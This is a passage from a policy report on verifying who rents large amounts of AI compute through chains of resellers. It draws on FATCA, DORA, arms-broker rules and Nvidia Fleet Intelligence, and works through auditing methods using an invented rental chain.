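FATCA reporting is also slow. Under Model 1, a government has nine months after the end of the year to send its data, so the IRS might not learn about an account opened in January until 21 months later. A 60-day training run would end long before then, so large compute rentals would have to be reported within days or weeks.

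### The EU's register of technology subcontractors

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes the end user record its chain of suppliers. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of all their contracts for technology services and give it to their supervisor on request. For services that support critical or important functions, the register must also include the subcontractors those services really depend on.

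Each company in the chain has a rank. Suppose a bank buys fraud-detection software from company P, which runs it on cloud Q, which rents servers from neocloud R. The bank enters P at rank 1, Q at rank 2 and R at rank 3, along with each company's identification code and the name of the company it supplies. Supervisors can then search for R across thousands of registers and see which banks would be affected if it failed.

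Supervisors have little direct power over R, but they supervise the bank, and P and Q want to keep the bank as a customer. The bank's contract with P must state whether P may subcontract a critical function and on what conditions. DORA goes further when the EU designates a foreign provider as critical. Financial firms may then keep using that provider only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months.

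When EU authorities ran a trial in 2024, only 6.5 per cent of nearly 1,000 registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, though half of the others failed fewer than five. By November 2025 the authorities had enough information to designate 19 critical providers, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

The ranks and identification codes would transfer easily to compute, with an extra entry for the number and type of chips, but the incentives would not. A bank wants to know whom it depends on because an outage could stop its business. A developer that rents through three resellers to stay hidden does not want to keep an accurate register. Even a truthful developer may not know which companies are further up the chain than its own supplier.

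### Registering arms brokers

A broker in one country can arrange a weapons sale between two others without handling the weapons. Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires each member to regulate brokering under its jurisdiction. Members choose the measures, which "may include requiring brokers to register or obtain written authorization".

US rules require arms brokers to register with the State Department, get approval for certain deals and report their activities every year. These duties apply to Americans anywhere, foreigners working in the United States, and foreign companies abroad that Americans own or control. A 2003 EU common position requires a licence for brokering between non-EU countries, and covers dealers who buy weapons in their own name and sell them on. A compute rule with the same scope would cover both brokers and resellers.

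The Arms Trade Treaty gives members no common way to punish a broker that works from a country with lax rules. Other members don't have to refuse deals with unregistered brokers, and Article 10 doesn't create a shared list for checking them. There is also little evidence that registration works. The best-known conviction of an arms dealer, Viktor Bout's in 2011, came from a sting in which American agents posed as buyers, not from a register. A compute agreement that copied only Article 10 would probably produce very different national rules, and intermediaries would gather where the rules were weakest.

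### A local representative

EU laws often require a foreign company that serves the European market to appoint a representative there. The General Data Protection Regulation requires this of many companies that handle Europeans' personal data, and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires it of cloud and data-centre providers. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can hold the representative itself liable. A representative gives officials a contact in Europe but does not guarantee that the company will respond. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 in 2021 for having no representative, and a company with no assets in Europe may be able to ignore such a fine. A compute provider's representative would need to hold copies of the customer records and be able to cut off access.

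### Host-state licences for compute intermediaries

A compute agreement could combine these rules. Each member state would license the intermediaries on its territory that pass on more than a set amount of AI compute. Cloud providers and resellers in member states would supply intermediaries only if they were licensed, and governments would exchange the reports. The table applies this to the part of the invented chain from cloud A in Japan through reseller B in Singapore and reseller C in Australia to company X.

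| Step | What happens in the chain | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Singapore licenses B, and Australia licenses C | Arms-broker registration |
| Check before supply | A finds B on a public list of licensees; B finds C there | Certificates for correspondent accounts |
| Report | C tells the Australian government that X is its customer | FATCA, Model 1 |
| Exchange | Australia sends the report to Japan | FATCA, Model 1 |
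| Suspension | If C stops reporting, Australia suspends its licence and B must disconnect it | Closure of correspondent accounts |

A would not learn X's name, and Japan would not have to enforce its law against an Australian company. A would have to do little more than look B up, so the same checks would not be repeated at every link in the chain. That should also reduce the temptation to stop doing business with whole countries. The agreement could also prohibit refusing a licensed reseller merely because of where it is based.

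Under the agreement, the host state would be responsible for its licensees. If Australia licensed C without checking it, or didn't pass on C's reports, Japan could complain to the Australian government. If complaints failed, the other members would need a way to penalise Australia. They could first refuse to accept C, then refuse new Australian licences, and only as a last resort refuse all Australian licences. A penalty that starts small is easier to use than the American threat to cut off a bank.

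The main uncertainty is whether host states would check carefully. A small country may earn fees and taxes from resellers while other countries bear the harm from a hidden training run. FATF deals with a similar problem by having countries assess one another and publishing lists of those that fall short. The banking data suggest that a country loses business if it is listed repeatedly but hardly any if it is listed briefly, so members could not expect one bad review to change much.

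A government might also hide a developer of its own by licensing a reseller, accepting a false customer name and passing it on as genuine. None of the four regimes deals well with this kind of official lie, because each relies on the home authority or the intermediary to tell the truth.

### A state that stays outside

Suppose Singapore does not join, so B cannot get a licence at home. Members could ban A from supplying B. They could also let B apply to Japan for a licence if it kept its records there and appointed a representative. FATCA offers a precedent, since a bank in a country without an agreement can register directly with the IRS.

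A third possibility comes from the Common Reporting Standard, the OECD's 2014 system for exchanging bank-account data. When certain investment companies from non-participating countries open an account at a bank in a participating country, the bank must report the people who control them. Japan could similarly allow A to rent to an unlicensed B only if A identified B's customers. B would have to show its customer list to a competitor, which would give Singapore's resellers a reason to ask their government to join.

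All three options depend on B needing GPUs in member states. Few resellers could stay out if members hosted 80 per cent of the world's rentable AI compute, but B could do without them if they hosted 20 per cent. The United States could impose FATCA because almost every large bank invests in American assets. It has never joined the Common Reporting Standard itself, apparently with little harm to its interests.

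The agreement would not cover data centres in the outside state. A developer could rent there from a local company, with no member's firm in the rental chain. If a member made the data centre's chips, members could still put pressure on it through its chip supply, but not through licences for intermediaries.

### A shell company that dissolves

C might be a company with one director and no employees that rents 700 GPUs for three months and then dissolves, leaving nobody to respond when Australia asks for its records. In the North Korean case, the front company in Hong Kong was also already defunct, according to IELR's *U.S. Court of Appeals Affirms Contempt Order Against 3 Chinese Banks*. Investigators could still pursue its records because its banks had them.

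American banks also may not open correspondent accounts for shell banks, which are foreign banks with no physical presence in any country, unless the shell is a regulated affiliate of a real bank. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that other foreign banks don't let shells use the correspondent accounts those banks hold with them. Under the regulations, physical presence means a fixed address, at least one full-time employee, operating records on the premises and inspection by the authority that granted the licence.

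Most compute resellers could easily meet that standard, but so could a determined front company with a rented office. The conditions would mainly stop companies that exist only on paper. A deposit would add some protection. For example, Australia could require C to deposit one month's rent (about $1.3 million for 700 H100s at $2.50 an hour each) and keep the money if C closed without handing over its records.

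The surest protection is to collect the information before C starts. If B could not activate the GPUs until Australia had confirmed receiving X's name, it would matter much less if C later disappeared. Australia would still have to check the name, because the people behind C could set up X as a second shell. US banks must keep records for five years after a foreign bank's last correspondent account closes, but a rule like this helps only if somebody is still there to keep the records.

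### Laws that forbid disclosure

Privacy laws protect the customer, so the customer can often consent to disclosure. Under FATCA, a bank that foreign law bars from reporting an American account must ask the holder for a waiver and close the account if it doesn't get one in a reasonable time. C could put such a waiver in its rental contract, and X would have to accept it or rent elsewhere. Waivers are easier to use with companies than with individuals, because European law may not accept an individual's consent as freely given.

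A blocking law protects the state's control over information, and a customer can't waive it. Chinese law barred the three banks from giving records to foreign authorities outside the legal-assistance process, according to Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (2019). The American court decided that the banks had to comply with the subpoenas anyway, after weighing the importance of the investigation, the lack of another way to get the records, both countries' interests and the likely hardship for the banks. Congress has since narrowed the defence, so that foreign privacy law can no longer be the sole ground for setting aside such a subpoena, according to Cohen, Massey and colleagues.

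A treaty can remove the conflict between the two countries' laws if the host state changes its own, as the Model 1 countries did. Article 48 of the EU's data-protection regulation is also a reason to use a treaty, because it recognises foreign orders to transfer personal data only if they rest on an international agreement, though it does not rule out other legal grounds for a transfer.

Nothing removes the conflict if the host state wants to keep it. China could forbid a reseller in Shanghai from naming its customers to anyone abroad, and the reseller's managers would risk punishment at home if they obeyed a foreign demand for the names. A member state could then bar its cloud providers from supplying that reseller, but it could not get the names of customers the reseller had already served.

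## Adding up and checking the reports

Even if every company in a resale chain reports honestly, officials can get the wrong totals when they add up the reports. They may count the same GPUs several times or overlook a large user that rents from several sellers, and both errors would occur with the invented chain.

### Counting GPUs more than once

Cloud A supplies all 2,048 of its H100s to customers. Reseller B passes on 900 of them, reseller C passes on 700 and marketplace D passes on 200. If each company reports everything it supplies, the sum is:

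2,048 + 900 + 700 + 200 = 3,848 GPUs

The site has only 2,048 GPUs. Officials counted the same GPUs again each time one company rented them to another, so the 300 that company X rents from C appear in the reports of A, B and C. If a treaty limited how much compute each country could rent out, a country with many resellers would seem closer to its limit than it was.

The correct total counts each GPU only where resale ends. A supplies 1,024 to X and its other customers, B uses 124 itself, C supplies 700 and D supplies 200, for a total of 2,048. Officials can calculate this only if every report separates GPUs supplied to other intermediaries from those supplied to end users.

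### Adding up one user's rentals

X's use is easy to underestimate because its three contracts total 12.7 million TPP, but each is well below the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12 million. It would be even easier to underestimate if X had signed two of the contracts through subsidiaries and the leases had begun and ended in different months.

| Seller | Where the seller got the GPUs | Customer on the contract | Ultimate parent | H100s | Million TPP | Months |
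|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | Its own hardware | X | X | 300 | 4.7 | January to June |
| Reseller C | Lease B-1 | X Labs | X | 300 | 4.7 | February to July |
| Marketplace D | Lease B-2 | X Research | X | 200 | 3.2 | March to May |

X is over the threshold from March to May, when it has all 800 GPUs. In February and June it has 600 GPUs, or 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. To work this out, an official needs the site, a lease reference, the parent company and the dates.

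The site matters because the US rule counts access at one data centre or across linked ones. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest. They also encourage companies to comment on how BIS adds up capacity, a method that may change because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

The lease reference prevents double counting. C's entry cites lease B-1, so officials know that these 300 GPUs are among the 700 that B has already reported supplying.

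If a report doesn't name the parent company, X Labs and X Research could look like unrelated customers. A US scheme for approving data-centre operators in advance added up the chips owned by an operator and all its parents and subsidiaries, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule abolished the scheme, but a tenancy report could count rented chips the same way. Many companies already have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code in a public database that also records parent companies. The code would not help if X secretly controlled a company through someone else.

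### Balancing each company's capacity

For every company in the chain, the following must hold in any period:

capacity taken in = capacity passed on + own use + idle capacity

A's incoming compute is the hardware it installs, while a reseller's is the hardware it rents from others. The natural unit is the GPU-hour, one GPU for one hour, because leases can start or stop mid-month, as when B's lease to C covers only the first 20 days of a 30-day month.

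| B's month | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Taken in from A: 1,024 GPUs for 720 hours | 737,280 |
| Passed on to C: 700 GPUs for 480 hours | 336,000 |
| Passed on to D: 200 GPUs for 720 hours | 144,000 |
| Own use: 124 GPUs for 720 hours | 89,280 |
| Still to explain | 168,000 |

B has to account for the remaining 168,000 GPU-hours. Either the GPUs were idle, B used them itself, or another customer had them. At a site with several types of chip, officials would multiply each type's hours by its TPP.

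Reports also need to include the number of GPUs a customer has at one time. A customer who rents 800 GPUs for a day gets 19,200 GPU-hours, about as many as one who rents 27 for a month, but only the first passes the threshold.

Each lease between two companies should appear in both their reports, as capacity the supplier passed on and as capacity the customer received. If C files nothing, B's report still shows that C received 700 GPUs. If C reports receiving only 500, the two reports differ by 200. If C reports all 700 but lists customers for only 400 and no use of its own, its report leaves 300 GPUs unaccounted for.

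A computer could quickly compare all the reports, and officials could then question the companies whose figures disagree. Judging by the EU's trial of its technology registers, there would be many such companies at first, and most of them would probably be honest.

### False reports that still balance

Suppose C reports company Y as the user of X's 300 GPUs. C's figures still balance, and no other company in the chain has a record of the user to compare with C's. Officials could write to Y and ask it to confirm the rental, as financial auditors do with a company's customers. An unconnected company would deny it, but a shell company that X had set up would confirm it.

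C could also claim to use all 700 GPUs itself. Heim and colleagues foresaw that AI companies running their own data centres might similarly avoid the rules by treating their use as internal or by not listing themselves as customers. A state could require evidence from any company that claims to use a large number of GPUs itself, such as the names of the staff who ran the work.

B and C could hide X by agreeing on false figures. B would report supplying 400 GPUs to C instead of 700, and using 424 itself instead of 124. C would report receiving 400 and supplying them to its other customers. Each company's figures would add up, the two reports would match, and X's 300 GPUs would appear as B's own use.

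A could leave X's other 300 GPUs out altogether by reporting 1,748 at the site instead of 2,048. To notice the omission, officials would need a separate count, such as the chip seller's delivery records or the import figures that Malaysia plans to collect.

### Audits of invoices and logins

An auditor can compare C's customer list with its invoices, bank statements and login records. If C lists Y as the user but X pays the bills, C has to explain why. If Y pays, the auditor still can't be sure that Y is the user, because X could have sent the money through Y.

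An auditor can learn more about the user from login records, which contain the account names and network addresses of the people working on the machines, but not necessarily the name of their employer. C could alter its copies of these records, but A's network logs are a second record that C doesn't control. Those logs would be less useful if users connected through a gateway at C.

The auditor should not depend on the company under audit. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* required an independent laboratory to review shipments of certain chips to China, but left the recipient to check its own remote customers. A recipient has more reason to overlook a problem with a paying customer than a laboratory has to misreport a chip's speed. Heim and colleagues had also complained that neither President Biden's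 order on AI nor the EU's proposed AI Act developed a practical system of random spot checks.

Random audits would be good at measuring how common false names are. If 5 per cent of leases had one, and auditors always recognised it, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60 would be:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Random audits are poor at finding one particular user. If only one of 1,000 leases had a false name, the same sample would have a 6 per cent chance of including it. It would make sense to audit all the largest leases and a random sample of the others.

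### Power and network data

The H100 version common in large clusters draws up to 700 watts, so 700 of them can draw 490 kilowatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. If C reports that its 700 GPUs were idle while A's meters show them drawing 400 kilowatts, C's report is wrong.

Power readings also give a rough check on A. Its 2,048 GPUs need about 1.4 megawatts at full load. If A reported only 500 GPUs but its building drew 3 megawatts, that would be a reason to inspect the building. But A may have other equipment there, and a low reading doesn't prove that there are few GPUs, since some may be idle.

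Network and power data can help connect X's three rentals. Heavy traffic between the GPUs that X rents from A, C and D would suggest that they work on the same job. Power use that rises and falls together in all three groups, as it often does in a training run, would suggest the same. Neither sign identifies X, but an auditor could use either to decide which contracts to compare. Both signs may be absent if X runs separate copies of a finished model on each group.

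### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can show

Nvidia already collects some of these readings through Fleet Intelligence, a program that operators install on their servers. It sends data on use, power, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud, where operators can view it. Nvidia originally presented the program as optional.

By early November 2026 Nvidia required new cloud partners in South-East Asia to use its chip-tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

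The company gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties.

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for verifying the location and identity of its customers' products, which means identifying the GPU rather than the tenant. Nvidia says the program collects only machine telemetry and state data, and the data it lists do not identify the renter. In the invented chain, A could use it to see that the GPUs it rents to B are busy and in good health, but not that X is using some of them.

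Operators can sort their machines by site, group and tag, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. A could tag B's servers with B's name, but the tag would be only as reliable as A. Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence to cloud tenants, so X could enrol the GPUs it rents. A company trying to hide would be unlikely to do so.

Fleet Intelligence is more useful for checking that the hardware is real. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia then compares the result with the values it expects. According to Exame, US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, and a replica could not produce a valid signature. But the check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A's 2,048 GPUs are H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, so Nvidia could not confirm them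 this way.

Nvidia can estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange signals with a server in a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds means the GPU is at most 200 kilometres away. It may be much closer, because indirect routes and busy networks add delay. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts this method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is within 20 miles of central Singapore, so officials might not be sure which country a chip was in.

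A more exact location would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't show who is using the GPUs. The location of the GPUs in Datasection's Osaka data centre is the same whether the tenant is Tencent or a Japanese university. Nvidia's reported quota for Chinese customers has the same problem, because Fleet Intelligence could count a cloud's GPUs, but Nvidia would have to rely on the cloud to report how many of them Chinese companies rent.

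The program monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, but it covers only Nvidia's chips. The data go to Nvidia, an American company that sells the chips and rents out compute, and some members of a treaty would probably not accept that. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so outsiders can at least inspect what it collects.

### Monitoring devices for AI agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six stronger ways for states to check each other's large AI projects under a treaty. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The approaches could eventually back each other up, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

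These devices would mainly show what the chips are doing, which may be enough for some rules. If inspectors could prove that nobody had done a forbidden training run at A's site, they would have less need to know who the tenants were. They would still need X's name if they found such a run, or if X had split its work among several sites and no single site looked suspicious.

A state could connect the work to a name by giving every large developer a registered digital key and requiring it to sign its jobs with that key. If monitoring devices recorded the key, X's jobs on all three groups of GPUs would have the same signature. X might borrow another company's key, but that company would then be answerable for X's work.

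### Test purchases

An inspector can pose as a customer and rent GPUs from C to see whether it asks for identification and whether it accepts an obviously weak document. The inspector can later check whether C reported the rental correctly. An inspector could also claim to be a reseller, to see whether C asks about the customers further down the chain. Renting 100 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs $6,000 a day.

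Test purchases would work well against careless sellers, including marketplaces that rent to anyone with an email address. They prove little about C's other customers, because C can treat every stranger correctly and still have a private arrangement to hide X. Inspectors would need legal permission to use false identities, and a seller that deals only with a few large customers might not rent to an unknown company.

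### Whistleblowers

Some employees of C would know about X, such as the engineer who set up its cluster or the salesperson who negotiated the price. One of them could expose an agreement between B and C even if all the reports matched. In tax enforcement, for example, Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told the US authorities about the bank's scheme to hide American accounts. He went to prison for his part in it, and in 2012 the IRS paid him a $104 million reward.

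A state can't rely on a whistleblower coming forward. A reseller may have only a handful of staff, all of whom profit from the arrangement, and a shell company may have none. An employee may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so officials would need invoices or logins to confirm the claim. Protection from dismissal and a share of any fine would encourage people to report, though neither helps much if the reseller's home country punishes them for the disclosure.

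### Which rentals to leave out

Exempting small customers saves money and protects privacy, but if sellers report only rentals above 12 million TPP, none of X's contracts will appear in the reports. The reporting minimum therefore has to be well below the threshold officials want to enforce. The table shows how many separate leases a user would need to reach 758 H100s without appearing in a report, assuming a rent of $2.50 an hour.

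| Largest rental exempt from reporting | Rent for 30 days | Leases needed to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | $14,400 | 95 |
| 64 H100s | $115,200 | 12 |
| 256 H100s | $460,800 | 3 |
| 757 H100s | $1.36 million | 2 |

If rentals of up to 256 H100s were exempt, officials would see X's two rentals of 300 GPUs but not its rental of 200, and would conclude that X was below the threshold. They would see all three if the exemption covered only rentals of up to 64. The lower limit looks like a reasonable compromise, since a customer would have to spend more than $115,000 a month before anyone reported its name. Students, hobbyists and most small companies spend far less.

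Sellers would still report the total for their exempt customers, without naming them, so that their figures balanced. A marketplace might report 200 GPUs across 150 customers. If that total suddenly rose, officials could ask whether some of the accounts belonged to the same customer.

The cost looks manageable for rentals above that minimum. Even an identity review costing $4,500, the upper end of the bank survey, would be about 4 per cent of the first month's rent on 64 H100s. Delay may trouble sellers more. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced an extra layer of compliance that took time. But he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Sellers would have a similar reason to accept tenancy reports if a customer's checks in one country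 counted in the others.

Officials can also add up the reports without seeing every name. A registry could give each large customer a single code for all its sellers to use in their reports, and keep the list of names separate. Staff comparing the reports would see 800 GPUs at A's site listed under one code, and would ask the registry for the name only when that total passed the threshold. Login records are more intrusive because they show when and where individual employees work. Auditors could inspect them at the reseller's office and take copies only if they found a discrepancy.
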